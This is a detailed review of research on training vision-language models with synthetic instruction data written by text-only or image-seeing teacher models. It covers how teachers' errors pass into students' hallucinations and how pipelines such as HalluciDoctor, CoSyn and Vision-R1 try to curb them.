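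A teacher model that sees the image can add more about colour, material, shape and exact position. Wang and colleagues counted words for these properties and found more of them per sample in GPT-4V's lessons. This is consistent with the gains on open-ended questions, but it also makes those gains harder to interpret, because the LLaVA-Bench judge gives detailed answers higher scores and cannot check whether the detail is right. The MM-Vet gain is better evidence because its grader compares each answer with a fixed one.

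The swap also changed more than whether the teacher could see the images. GPT-4V had finer annotations, and the new data covered more photographs and had no separate set of reasoning questions. So the experiment supports preferring the GPT-4V dataset as a whole for open-ended answers, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from seeing the images. When Wang and colleagues trained on both datasets, the POPE score recovered fully, while one of the other two scores fell most of the way back and the other fell part of the way. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text-only teacher's data was simply worse.

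### Medical images, where the caption knows more

Medical figures are a harder case because captions in research papers often include facts that the image doesn't show. LLaVA-Med, a 2023 medical version of LLaVA, was trained on about 57,000 questions and answers. A text-only model wrote them from figure captions in PubMed papers and the passages that refer to those figures.

In *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) call this "blinded" rewriting and compare it with the alternatives. In their main example, a figure shows three slices of a head scan after surgery, and the caption reports that a haemorrhage has been completely reabsorbed. Text-only GPT-4 rewrote the caption as if there were a single slice. GPT-4V, given the image without the caption, described a contrast injection that the patient had not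 received. Given both, GPT-4V described all three slices and connected them correctly to the haemorrhage.

They then made four versions of the same 60,000 lessons and added each to the training of the same student. The table shows the percentage of questions the student answered correctly on four medical tests, and the average across them.

| Lessons added | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA | PMC-VQA | Average |
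|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Original captions | 53.5 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 50.5 |
| Text-only GPT-4, from the caption | 56.5 | 63.7 | 54.0 | 39.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4V, from the image | 55.0 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 35.3 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4V, from both | 56.8 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 40.8 | 54.2 |

The teacher with both sources did best on every test, but it led the blind teacher by only 0.3 to 1.7 points. The blind teacher beat the image-only teacher on three of the four tests. For these scans, an expert's caption helped the teacher more than the picture did, at least with the GPT-4V of 2024. A current model might read a scan better, but one picture still would not show that the haemorrhage had been there before.

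Three medical experts rated descriptions of 90 of the images and found a larger difference in quality. They gave the original captions high marks for accuracy and low marks for relevance and completeness. Text-only rewriting made the captions more relevant but left them incomplete. Descriptions written from the image alone were relevant and complete but less accurate. Those written from both the image and the caption did well on all three measures.

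Chen and colleagues used the combined method to build PubMedVision, a dataset of 1.3 million lessons. It raised the student's average on the four tests from 51.0% to 62.7%, while LLaVA-Med's data raised it to 55.6%. PubMedVision is also more than twice as large and uses different images, so the seven-point gap is not a fair measure of the effect of blindness. In a matched comparison at 60,000 lessons, the difference was less than one point, so size and selection probably explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not run a blind teacher on the full set, so the effect of sight at that scale is unknown.

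### Restricting the teacher to the caption

A developer who is mainly worried about the model inventing details can tell it not to. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, told text-only GPT models to use only what was in the caption and to skip any question that the caption could not answer. A filter removed leftovers such as "according to the caption", and the program tried again if nothing was left. This method, CAP2QA, produced 873,631 questions and answers from COCO captions.

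Two copies of the same vision-language model were fine-tuned, one on LLaVA's data and the other on CAP2QA's, and each was asked what objects were in a set of COCO photographs. The copy trained on LLaVA's data mentioned at least one object that wasn't there in 76% of its answers, compared with 9% for the copy trained on CAP2QA's.

Part of this drop may come from answer length, since these CHAIR scores are counted per answer. LLaVA's training answers average 60.7 words and CAP2QA's average 5.4. If a student had an independent 9% chance of an error in every 5.4 words, a 60.7-word answer would contain at least one error about 65% of the time. If the students' answers were as long as the ones they trained on, length alone could account for most of the drop.

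But length does not explain why the CAP2QA student also found more of the objects that were there, with a recall of 0.32 against 0.21 for the student with the wordier lessons. It also did better on OK-VQA, a test of questions that need outside knowledge, even though its lessons had excluded such questions. Cha and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA data may have been a poor match for this small student, whose language model had only 1.3 billion weights.

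The restriction removes invented details but doesn't fix omissions. It also excludes most of what a strong language model could contribute, because explanations and advice inherently go beyond the caption.

### Giving the teacher a better description

Another approach is to give the teacher a more detailed description. In *SVIT* (2023), Zhao, Wu and colleagues gave text-only GPT-4 the annotations of Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 pictures in which people had described dozens of separate regions in each. GPT-4 wrote 4.2 million lessons from them. Zhao and colleagues checked the lessons for 20 images by hand and judged that about 5% of the questions could have had a better answer. Some faults came from the annotators, who had labelled a toy bunny in one picture as a teddy bear. Others came from GPT-4 combining correct facts incorrectly. For example, it put a telephone on a table full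 of magazines, but the phone was on the room's other table.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that far more of the yes-or-no questions had the answer yes than no, and that a student trained on them tended to answer yes. A description, however long, lists what is in a picture, so a teacher model working from one will mostly write questions about things that are there. The researchers corrected the imbalance by resampling the questions.

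*Instructify* (Hansen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in one open system that converts the annotations of more than 40 datasets into lessons. When several datasets annotate the same photograph, the program merges their annotations. Software with access to the image then estimates the outline and depth of each object, and the program arranges the objects in an indented list, with a hand listed under the man it belongs to. A text-only model turns this list into sentences, writes questions and answers from them, and checks each answer against the full set of sentences.

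The teacher makes fewer errors when it receives the outline instead of a plain list of boxes. Hansen and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found errors in 19 of 194 exchanges (9.8%) with the outline, compared with 32 of 173 (18.5%) with the list. They counted an exchange as correct if it matched either the image or the annotations, so these figures leave out mistakes copied from the annotators. The conversion to an outline also introduces new mistakes. In one of their examples, the outline groups a man's arms under the word "several", and the teacher writes that he "has several arms outstretched".

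To test the result, they rebuilt LLaVA's synthetic data from the same photographs, captions and boxes, but replaced GPT-4 with Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model. The student's average over twelve tests rose from 52.4% to 52.9%. By 2025, then, an open text-only model could write the lessons about as well as GPT-4 had, but the better format improved the student only slightly. Adding 14 more sources of annotations raised the gain to 0.8 points. Doubling the number of lessons as well raised it to 2.6 points, but about two fifths of that came from one test, ChartQA, and the added sources included a little of ChartQA's own training data.

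Hansen and colleagues also tried replacing a teacher that could see images with one that couldn't. GPT-4V's lessons about documents and charts, written for an earlier project, raised a student's average score by 2.5 points. Gemma's replacements, written only from annotations and automatically extracted text, raised it by 3.6. The difference again came from ChartQA. The annotations given to Gemma included 26,356 existing questions and answers from ChartQA, and the student's score on that test rose by 20.5 points, against 5.7 with GPT-4V's lessons. On the other eleven tests, the average gain was 2.0 points with Gemma and 2.2 with GPT-4V. Gemma therefore roughly matched GPT-4V on material where most of the content is text that software can extract.

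Converting annotations into training data has therefore become cheap and repeatable, and the resulting data is still used. In 2026, Palacios and colleagues trained on the standard LLaVA-1.5 mixture, partly because its training recipe is fully public. The quality of the annotations now seems to matter more than the choice of a text-only teacher, and few picture collections have annotations as dense as Visual Genome's.

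### Starting from the code that draws the picture

A developer can avoid the gap between picture and description by writing the description first. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, did this with a system called CoSyn. Given a request such as "book covers", a language model picks a topic, makes up the content and writes a program that draws it. The computer runs the program to get the image. A language model then reads the program, without the image, and writes questions and answers. In symbols, with q for the request, C for the code, I for the image and T for the lesson text,

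P(I, T | q) = P(C | q) · P(I | C) · P(T | C)

The code determines the image completely, so in principle the description contains everything in the image, and the information bound imposes no limit. Starting from code also removes a common source of false statements. If the teacher invents a company's sales figures and the program then draws the chart from them, the figures match the chart.

Yang and colleagues generated 400,000 images this way, including charts, receipts, circuit diagrams and sheet music, with 2.7 million lessons about them. A student with 7 billion weights, trained on this and other data, averaged 80.9% on seven tests of reading charts, documents and screens. Llama 3.2 11B, the next-best open model in their comparison, averaged 77.0%, and GPT-4V averaged 72.8%. Adding the synthetic images to the tests' own training data improved the student by 3.6 points, compared with 1.4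 points from adding a million images from older datasets.

The lessons also helped with real photographs. Yang and colleagues wrote 100 questions about photos of nutrition labels, and a student model fine-tuned on 7,000 synthetic labels answered them better than most open models, some of which had trained on millions of images.

Code is an awkward way to describe exactly where something appears on the page, because the drawing software works that out when it runs. To teach a student to point at things, Yang and colleagues had the language model add a coloured dot to the program at the right spot, then redrew the picture and measured where the dot appeared. A student trained on 65,000 of these images clicked in the right place on 68.0% of a set of real screenshots, compared with 68.5% for one trained on 155,000 human-annotated images and 74.9% for one trained on both.

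GPT-4o-mini, the language model that wrote these questions, accepts images, but Yang and colleagues withheld the picture because the code was a better source. However, code can contain details that can't be read from the picture. The code for a bar chart may set a bar to 47.3 when the axis only lets a reader estimate a value between 45 and 50. If the teacher asks for the exact value, it trains the student to state a figure it cannot read. The method also works only for pictures that a program can draw convincingly, which excludes most photographs, and Yang and colleagues caution that synthetic images may miss some of the complexity of real ones.

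### Page structure in place of screenshots

A web page, like a generated chart, is drawn from code, but the code is long and full of styling instructions. In *Harnessing Webpage UIs for Text-Rich Visual Understanding*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2024) instead used the accessibility tree, a compact list of a page's headings, links, buttons and text that browsers produce for tools such as screen readers. The text-only model Llama 3 70B read the trees of a million pages and wrote captions, questions and instructions, which the developers paired with screenshots. These and other tasks taken directly from the page code make up MultiUI, a dataset of 7.3 million samples.

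The tree often contains little information about the pictures on a page, because website owners describe them in a few words or not at all. Liu, Ou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini caption the pictures, and Llama wrote questions from the captions. For other tasks, they recorded the answer directly instead of asking a model. For example, to teach a student what a link does, they had a program click the link and record the title of the page that opened.

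Adding MultiUI to LLaVA-1.5's data improved the students' scores by more than 20% on all nine tests of understanding websites and apps. The students also got better at reading scanned documents and charts, which MultiUI did not contain as such.

An accessibility tree leaves out colours and decoration, so lessons written from it will contain little about how a page looks. The tree can also list elements that are missing from the student's screenshot. Many sites include text meant only for screen readers, such as a link for skipping to the main content, and a tree can cover parts of the page below the window. If the teacher asks about one of these elements, the student learns to report something that is not in its input. If each element's position is known, a program can drop those outside the window, but the position does not show whether something else, such as a cookie notice, is covering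 the element.

A detector that works from the screenshot avoids most of this problem, because it can only detect what is visible on the screen. *ILuvUI* (2023) uses this approach to adapt LLaVA's method to app screens. A detection model finds the buttons, text fields and other elements, a program turns them into text, and a language model writes the lessons. Google's ScreenAI (2024) also learned from questions that a language model wrote from automatic annotations of screenshots. However, the detector can miss a small icon or mistake a button for a label, and the teacher will then write a lesson based on the mistake.

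## Do students inherit the teacher's errors?

Students learn some of the false statements in their training data. Much of the early evidence comes from LLaVA's data. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how many sentences in that data were false, deleted many of the false claims, and compared students trained on the original and edited data.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, text-only GPT-4 described a group of people in a park. It wrote that they had gathered to fly kites, that one kite was red, and that a few traffic lights were visible. In the photograph, the people are sitting and watching, the kite is red and black, and there are no traffic lights. Yu and colleagues call these errors relation, attribute and object hallucinations, respectively, and they extended CHAIR to measure the share of sentences that contain each kind. They counted relation and attribute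 errors only for objects that were in the photograph, so that an invented traffic light would not count twice.

By this measure, 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's data named an absent object, 36.0% had a wrong relation and 33.7% had a wrong attribute. One sentence can contain all three errors, so the rates can't be added. The rates were similar, at 22.6%, 35.6% and 31.6%, in a much smaller dataset of 3,500 descriptions that ChatGPT had polished for MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model.

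These figures are estimates because the existing human annotations were incomplete, especially for relations and attributes. Yu and colleagues filled the gaps using GroundingDINO, an object detector, to identify objects, and BLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, to assess relations and attributes. Both models can make mistakes, and determining whether someone is flying a kite or watching one is harder than detecting the kite.

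### Checking each claim against the photograph

To find the false claims automatically, Yu and colleagues asked other models about the photograph and looked for disagreement. One description of a meal, for instance, included a clock in the background. The program worked in five steps:

1. A parser split the description into short claims about objects, attributes and relations, such as "clock, placed in, background".
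2. ChatGPT turned each claim into a question that the claim would answer: "What is placed in the background of the image?"
3. Three vision-language models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, answered the question from the photograph.
4. A smaller language model scored how well each answer agreed with the claim, and the program averaged the three scores.
5. If the average was below 0.5, ChatGPT deleted the claim and tidied the sentence around it.

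The clock failed this test, while the table and the meal passed. Across the whole dataset, the share of sentences with an absent object fell to 8.3%, the share with a wrong relation fell to 20.7%, and the share with a wrong attribute fell to 17.1%. The descriptions became about 9% shorter.

The three models are not fully independent. InstructBLIP starts from BLIP-2's weights, MiniGPT-4 is also built on BLIP-2, and BLIP-2 is the successor to the model that supplied the labels for relations and attributes. If they all misread a photograph in the same way, the false claim passes the check and isn't counted as an error. A small manual evaluation still supports the result. On 200 samples from each version, the cleaned data scored a total of 451 for accuracy and the original scored 371, while their quality scores were almost the same (405 and 412).

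The cut-off matters because the check also deletes true claims. In *HalluciDoctor*'s supplement, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed how often the student hallucinated (13.8% against 13.6%, averaged over several measures). But the student's score on MME, a yes-or-no test of general visual ability, fell from 1,207 to 739. At 0.9, the program was probably deleting almost everything.

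### What happened to the students

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, after their alignment stage, on different versions of the data, with all other settings unchanged. They then asked the students for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs that were not in LLaVA's data. The descriptions were of similar length. The table shows the percentage of sentences with each kind of error and the total MME score. The last version of the data, with added counterfactual examples, also contains edited photographs in which an object appears in an unusual place.

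| Student | Training data | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original LLaVA | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 1,149 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 1,207 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned, with counterfactuals | 16.6 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 1,276 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Original LLaVA | 32.6 | 32.0 | 29.1 | 1,243 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned | 22.2 | 21.1 | 24.2 | 1,325 |
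| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned, with counterfactuals | 19.3 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 1,417 |

Both students made fewer errors of every kind after training on the cleaned data, and their general ability improved slightly. Since only the data changed, this is good evidence that the deleted claims caused some of the errors.

The students improved less than their training data did, though. Cleaning removed about 70% of the sentences that mentioned absent objects from the training data, but such sentences fell by only 44% in MiniGPT-4's descriptions and 32% in mPLUG-Owl's. If the relationship were linear, training data with no absent objects would still leave them in about 13% of MiniGPT-4's sentences and 18% of mPLUG-Owl's. Two points are too few to establish a linear relationship, but the gap suggests that a good part of the problem has other sources.

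### Objects that usually appear together

The invented objects were often ones that usually appear alongside something else in the scene. Yu and colleagues give the example of cars and roads. When a caption mentions a road, a car is likely to be there too, so a text-only teacher that adds one will often be right. When it is wrong, the photograph still shows the road, so the student can learn to treat a road as evidence of a car, like the student that reported clocks in old-fashioned kitchens.

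Deleting the false cars only partly solves this, because roads and cars also go together in the true sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore added counterfactual examples, which put an object where it rarely appears. The difficulty is choosing a scene that is unusual but still plausible. For an object that the teacher had invented, such as a car, they found its most frequent companion, say a road. They then scored every other kind of object i by

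S_i = (n* / n_i) × (m_i / n*) = m_i / n_i

Here n* is how often cars appear with roads, n_i is how often cars appear with object i, and m_i is how often roads appear with object i. The full formula also caps the second factor at 1, which the short form on the right leaves out. If cows appeared with roads 200 times but with cars only 10 times, cows would score 20, and a picture of a cow would be a good place to add a car.

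An image generator then drew the object, a language model picked its position and size, and software pasted it into the photograph. In one case, GPT-4 had invented a bird in a room where a girl was reading. The program removed that bird from the text, pasted a generated bird into a photograph of children in a supermarket, and added the sentence "There is also a bird in the image."

These examples reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences that mentioned absent objects from 19.6% to 16.6%. Additional training data could explain some of that drop. But the student hallucinated more when Yu and colleagues removed the factor that favours rare combinations, so the choice of scenes seems to have helped.

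### How much of the error comes from the data?

The reference labels are one reason for caution about the size of these effects. Humans annotated the 500 test photographs, but Yu and colleagues added labels from several models, including BLIP-2. A student trained on text that BLIP-2 helped edit may therefore get credit for sharing BLIP-2's mistakes. Another reason for caution is that Yu and colleagues chose the 0.5 cut-off using the same kinds of tests that they report.

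The labelling problem is less of a concern for the POPE results, because people annotated the objects in POPE's photographs. On the adversarial version, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 68.5% with the cleaned data and to 71.9% with the counterfactuals. On the random version it rose less, from 75.1% to 79.1% and 80.1% respectively. So the improvement is real, even if the model-made labels exaggerate its size.

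The original MiniGPT-4, without this fine-tuning, hallucinated least of all, which is harder to interpret. Averaged over the three kinds of error and two ways of counting them, its hallucination rate was 9.2%, against 21.7% after training on LLaVA's data, 13.8% on the cleaned data and 12.0% with the counterfactuals. But its MME score, a measure of general ability, was only 539, less than half that of any fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning on LLaVA's flawed data therefore more than doubled both the hallucination rate and the MME score. Cleaning the data undid about two thirds of the increase in hallucination and kept all of the gain in MME score.

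The remaining third could come from false claims that the check missed, or from how much the student writes. For a photograph of an old furniture shop with a statue of a cow outside, the original model wrote two vague sentences about a storefront in a city. After training on LLaVA's data, it wrote four sentences and added a bus, two parked bicycles and a pedestrian crossing the street. Yu and colleagues identify the pedestrian as a hallucination that came from that data.

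Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, measured how caption length affects errors within a single model. They trained their models on 400,000 short captions from COCO and 23,000 long descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA, then asked for both kinds of caption. When a model based on Vicuna wrote short captions of about 10 words, 4.5% of the objects it named were absent from the picture. In long captions of roughly 95 words, 17.5% were absent. The long captions named four times as many objects, so they averaged more than one false object each, compared with one in every 14 short captions. They also covered 80% of the objects that were present, compared with 59% for the short ones.

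However, this comparison does not separate the effect of caption length from that of inherited errors. The models had learned to write short captions from people who could see the photographs, and long ones from GPT-4, which could not. Long captions may contain more errors because their later sentences describe more than the model can make out, or because the long training examples contained details GPT-4 had invented.

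Length is a weaker explanation for the difference between LLaVA's original data and the cleaned version. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the students' descriptions from 1 to 5 on detail and on accuracy. The student trained on the cleaned data scored almost the same on detail as the one trained on the original data (4.2 against 4.3), but higher on accuracy (2.7 against 1.9). GPT-4 judged accuracy from captions and boxes, so its ratings, like those of LLaVA's judge, are mainly useful for comparing students.

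### A habit of saying yes

A student could hallucinate because it has learned particular false associations, such as between cars and roads, or because it has learned a general habit of asserting things without checking them. It could learn that habit even if every sentence in the training data were true, as SVIT's surplus of questions with the answer "yes" suggested.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 training examples, some with false premises. Text-only GPT-4 wrote the examples, mainly from Visual Genome's detailed annotations. Those with false premises mention an object or activity that isn't in the picture, give a real object the wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour for a woman's clothes, or change a name or fact in a news caption. The answer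 corrects the mistake. Ten annotators checked 500 samples and judged 85% of the answers acceptable.

To see how much the balance mattered, they trained a student to answer yes or no on different mixtures and tested it separately on true and false premises.

| True to false premises in training | Accuracy on true premises | Accuracy on false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Only true | 97% | 5% |
| 2:1 | 95% | 50% |
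| 1:1 | 92% | 85% |
| 1:2 | 87% | 86% |
| Only false | 10% | 98% |

A student trained only on true premises accepted nearly every false one, and a student trained only on false premises rejected nearly every true one. These students had mostly learned which answer was usual. A student trained on an even mixture had to use the picture, and it lost only five points on true premises. This is strong evidence that students can learn a habit from data that contains no false statements, at least for yes-or-no answers. It also shows that a text-only teacher can supply the correction if its annotations are detailed enough to write convincing false premises.

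It is less clear how well the correction carries over to other tasks. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 52% to 86% after training on LRV-Instruction. But MiniGPT-4 scored 64.4% when Yu and colleagues trained it on the same dataset, well below the 75.1% it reached with LLaVA's data. Its scores imply it still said yes to about two thirds of the questions about absent objects. Its descriptions had fewer errors, with absent objects in 24.9% of sentences, against 35.0% for the student trained on LLaVA's data. They were also less detailed, which is unsurprising because LRV-Instruction limits answers to 30 words. So a student can make fewer errors in its descriptions without getting better at saying no to questions about absent objects.

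Text-only rewriting can also reduce the habit without any negative examples. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT extract the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the captions of 500 images, then write five new captions around each caption's words, with different details each time (*Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*). Further training on these 2,500 captions improved all four vision-language models they tested. MiniGPT-4's F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its yes answers with how many present objects it recognises, rose by 7% on POPE and by 10% on a new set of 200 questions about attributes, actions and relations. LLaVA, which had answered yes to most questions, did so less often.

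A likely explanation is that the words from the original caption appeared in all five versions while ChatGPT's additions varied, so the additions partly averaged out. But Wang, He and colleagues compared these students with ones that had no further training, so repeating the original captions might have helped as well.

### Training on facts the student doesn't know

Text-only experiments can isolate this question better, because researchers can test what a model knows before they train it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S model factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question 170 times with varied prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts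 and tested it on other questions.

Every fact in the training data was true. Even so, the unknown ones did harm once the model had learned them. Over the course of training, this formula fitted its accuracy on the test questions well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it had learned. The harm extended to different kinds of questions. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is located made the model worse at saying who founded an unrelated company. When the training data consisted entirely of unknown facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

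The model learned unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. This limits the comparison with vision-language models, which often train on each example only once. But a false pattern such as cars on roads appears in many different examples, so a student can learn it in a single pass.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more specific account of what the model learns. When it can't work out the answer to a training example, it can still reduce its loss by producing the kind of answer that such examples usually have. They call this an intelligent "blind guess", and define it as the single distribution of answers P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

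P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

where s_i is the target answer for example i and L is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is just how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. The less familiar a new question was, the more often the model chose B or C. In a second experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply mostly to unfamiliar questions. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model gave that reply as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones.

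The visual counterpart of an unfamiliar fact is a detail that the student's encoder can't make out, such as a clock too small to recognise. If a teacher confidently describes such details, whether from the caption or by guessing, this account predicts that the student will also confidently describe details it can't make out. Lessons that express uncertainty should help only if they do so about those details, which a text-only teacher can't identify.

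Training a model to admit uncertainty can also reduce the number of questions it gets right. Gekhman and colleagues used the same relabelling on a training set that was half unknown facts. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for a model that answered everything.

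More recently, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a general habit of answering without knowledge is the main cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they repeated the earlier experiment with newer models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but did not fall when the training data contained only known facts. They then invented new facts with two kinds of names. A general habit should have made both kinds equally harmful, but names that resembled real ones caused a lot of forgetting, while random strings of letters and numbers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

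New facts therefore seem to interfere with similar ones that the model already has. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that a model that had learned a new fact became more likely to produce the name in that fact's answer, even in unrelated contexts. *PRISM* (2026) cites a related finding that training on poorly known facts led models to give generic but plausible answers about subjects they had information on. The equivalent for images would be a student that describes a typical kitchen when its encoder has registered an unusual one.

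Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Their experiment therefore explains lost knowledge better than it explains the effect Kang and colleagues studied, where a model confidently answers questions it never knew the answer to. Both effects could occur in the same student.

Their remedy is to train briefly on known facts, save a copy of the model, and then penalise the student for moving far from the copy's predictions. This reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 and barely affected how well the model learned the new facts. It would therefore protect the earlier knowledge of a student with a text-only teacher, but the student would probably still learn the teacher's invented facts.

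### Errors that start in the student

Object hallucination is older than text-only teachers. The captioning model that described a bench in a photograph without one dates from 2018, before language models were writing training data about images. A vision-language model's errors can also come from its encoder, its pretrained language model or the connection between them.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these parts of LLaVA separately in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. With photographs, the 7B model got 85% to 87% of POPE's questions right, depending on the version. When they replaced each photograph with a written list of its objects, the same model's language component got at least 99.7% right. CLIP, LLaVA's encoder, was right only 83% to 87% of the time when matching an image to a sentence that named either a present or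 an absent object.

For simple questions about common objects, most of the remaining errors seem to arise before the input reaches the language model. This may be why replacing text-only GPT-4 with GPT-4V as the teacher did not improve POPE scores in the LVIS-Instruct4V experiment. But looking up an object in a list is easy, and a model that does it perfectly may still describe things that aren't there when it writes a long description.

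On harder questions, the language model made many mistakes even when given the correct information as text. The 7B model's language component answered 79.5% of questions about relations correctly before LLaVA's training, but only 63.2% afterwards. Errors about relations were also the most common kind in LLaVA's data, so inherited errors are a possible cause. However, the component's accuracy on attributes rose from 57.2% to 68.3%, although a third of the sentences in the data had a wrong attribute, so the training evidently had effects other than passing on errors.

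The connector kept most of the visual information. A simple classifier lost less than 2% of its accuracy when it used features from after the connector instead of before. But those features had almost no numerical similarity to the language model's representation of the matching captions. Jing and colleagues see this as another possible cause of hallucination, though the model can evidently use the features well enough to answer most questions.

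Training a model to locate objects doesn't stop it from hallucinating either. Geigle and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of examples that link phrases to regions of a picture. Their models became good at finding the right region but hallucinated about as often as before, in both short and long captions. For example, one model described a woman who was not in the painting it was shown and drew a box where it claimed she was.

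## What happens when a text-only model writes the reasoning about an image?

By 2025 developers could show a teacher model the image itself, but some prominent projects that year went back to describing it in words so they could use DeepSeek-R1, which accepted only text. R1, whose weights DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, in which it rechecked its own steps. OpenAI's o1 also reasoned at length, but OpenAI did not show customers the full text. Anyone could copy R1's reasoning, and no open model reasoned better. To teach a vision-language model to reason like R1, developers had to represent diagrams and charts in text, as Liu and colleagues had done with photographs for LLaVA.

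### From a picture to R1's reasoning

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, started from two older datasets with about 360,000 questions about images. They gave an image, its question and the correct answer to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, which wrote a first draft containing a description and some reasoning. They used this draft to bring out which details of the image mattered, but didn't train on it, because such reasoning goes straight to its conclusion without doubts or checks.

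The vision-language model then received the image and the question again, together with the draft, and wrote a description containing "all the necessary details of the image to answer the question correctly". One image is a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati from 2009 to 2019. A description written without a draft explained the axes and mentioned that each bar had a figure above it, but left out the figures. Given that description, R1 wrote that the data were missing and suggested 34.2 "as per real data", noting that this was an assumption. The description written with the draft listed the figures, and R1 gave the correct answer, 40.1.

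After R1 reasoned from the descriptions, Huang and colleagues kept only the examples whose final answer matched the known one, and used simple rules to remove reasoning that contradicted itself. They also replaced some words so that the text would make sense next to an image, since a student looking at a chart should presumably not refer to "the description". They then paired the reasoning with the original images, which gave 200,000 examples. The word "wait" occurs in them 585,719 times, or almost three times per example on average. In one of the older datasets, which has 100,000 examples, it occurs 2,300 times.

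He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used this method in *Seeing is Believing?* to teach a student model to reason about blurred documents. GPT-4o described the images for R1, which could not process them itself.

The pipeline has a weakness: the correct answer enters it before R1 does any reasoning. The first draft is written to reach that answer, and the description is based on the draft. The better description of the Kiribati chart ends by stating the 2019 rate, which is the answer. The student therefore gets an example that treats the bar's value as already known, even though reading the bar is the hard part. A vision-language model that knows the answer but misreads the picture may also describe it incorrectly to fit the answer.

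### What the student gained

Huang and colleagues first trained the student on the 200,000 examples of reasoning, a supervised step called a cold start, and then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the student wrote several solutions to each of about 10,000 maths problems with images, and training made the solutions with correct answers more probable. The 7B student's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, rose from 68.1% to 73.5%, just below o1's 73.9%.

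That gain reflects both stages. The table shows averages over MathVista and two other maths tests with images.

| Training of the 7B student | Average score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | – |
| R1's reasoning only | 44.5 | 3,566 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.7 | 1,285 |
| Reinforcement learning only, staged length limit | 51.8 | – |
| Both, long solutions allowed throughout | 47.7 | 3,107 |
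| Both, staged length limit | 55.4 | 2,057 |

Training on R1's reasoning alone made the student worse. The student learned to write long solutions, but its correct ones were mostly among the shorter ones. Reinforcement learning helped much more when Huang and colleagues limited solutions to 4,000 tokens at first and 8,000 later. Under the same limits, the student with the cold start scored 3.6 points higher than the one without it, which is the fairest estimate of what R1's reasoning contributed. The rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which the student worked from the real images and a program checked its answers, which gave it information that R1 lacked.

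The cold start alone raised the scores of a weaker student, Llama 3.2 11B, from 48.6% to 62.7% on MathVista and from 40.3% to 49.5% on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations. Training on R1's reasoning therefore does not have to increase hallucination, even though R1 never sees the images.

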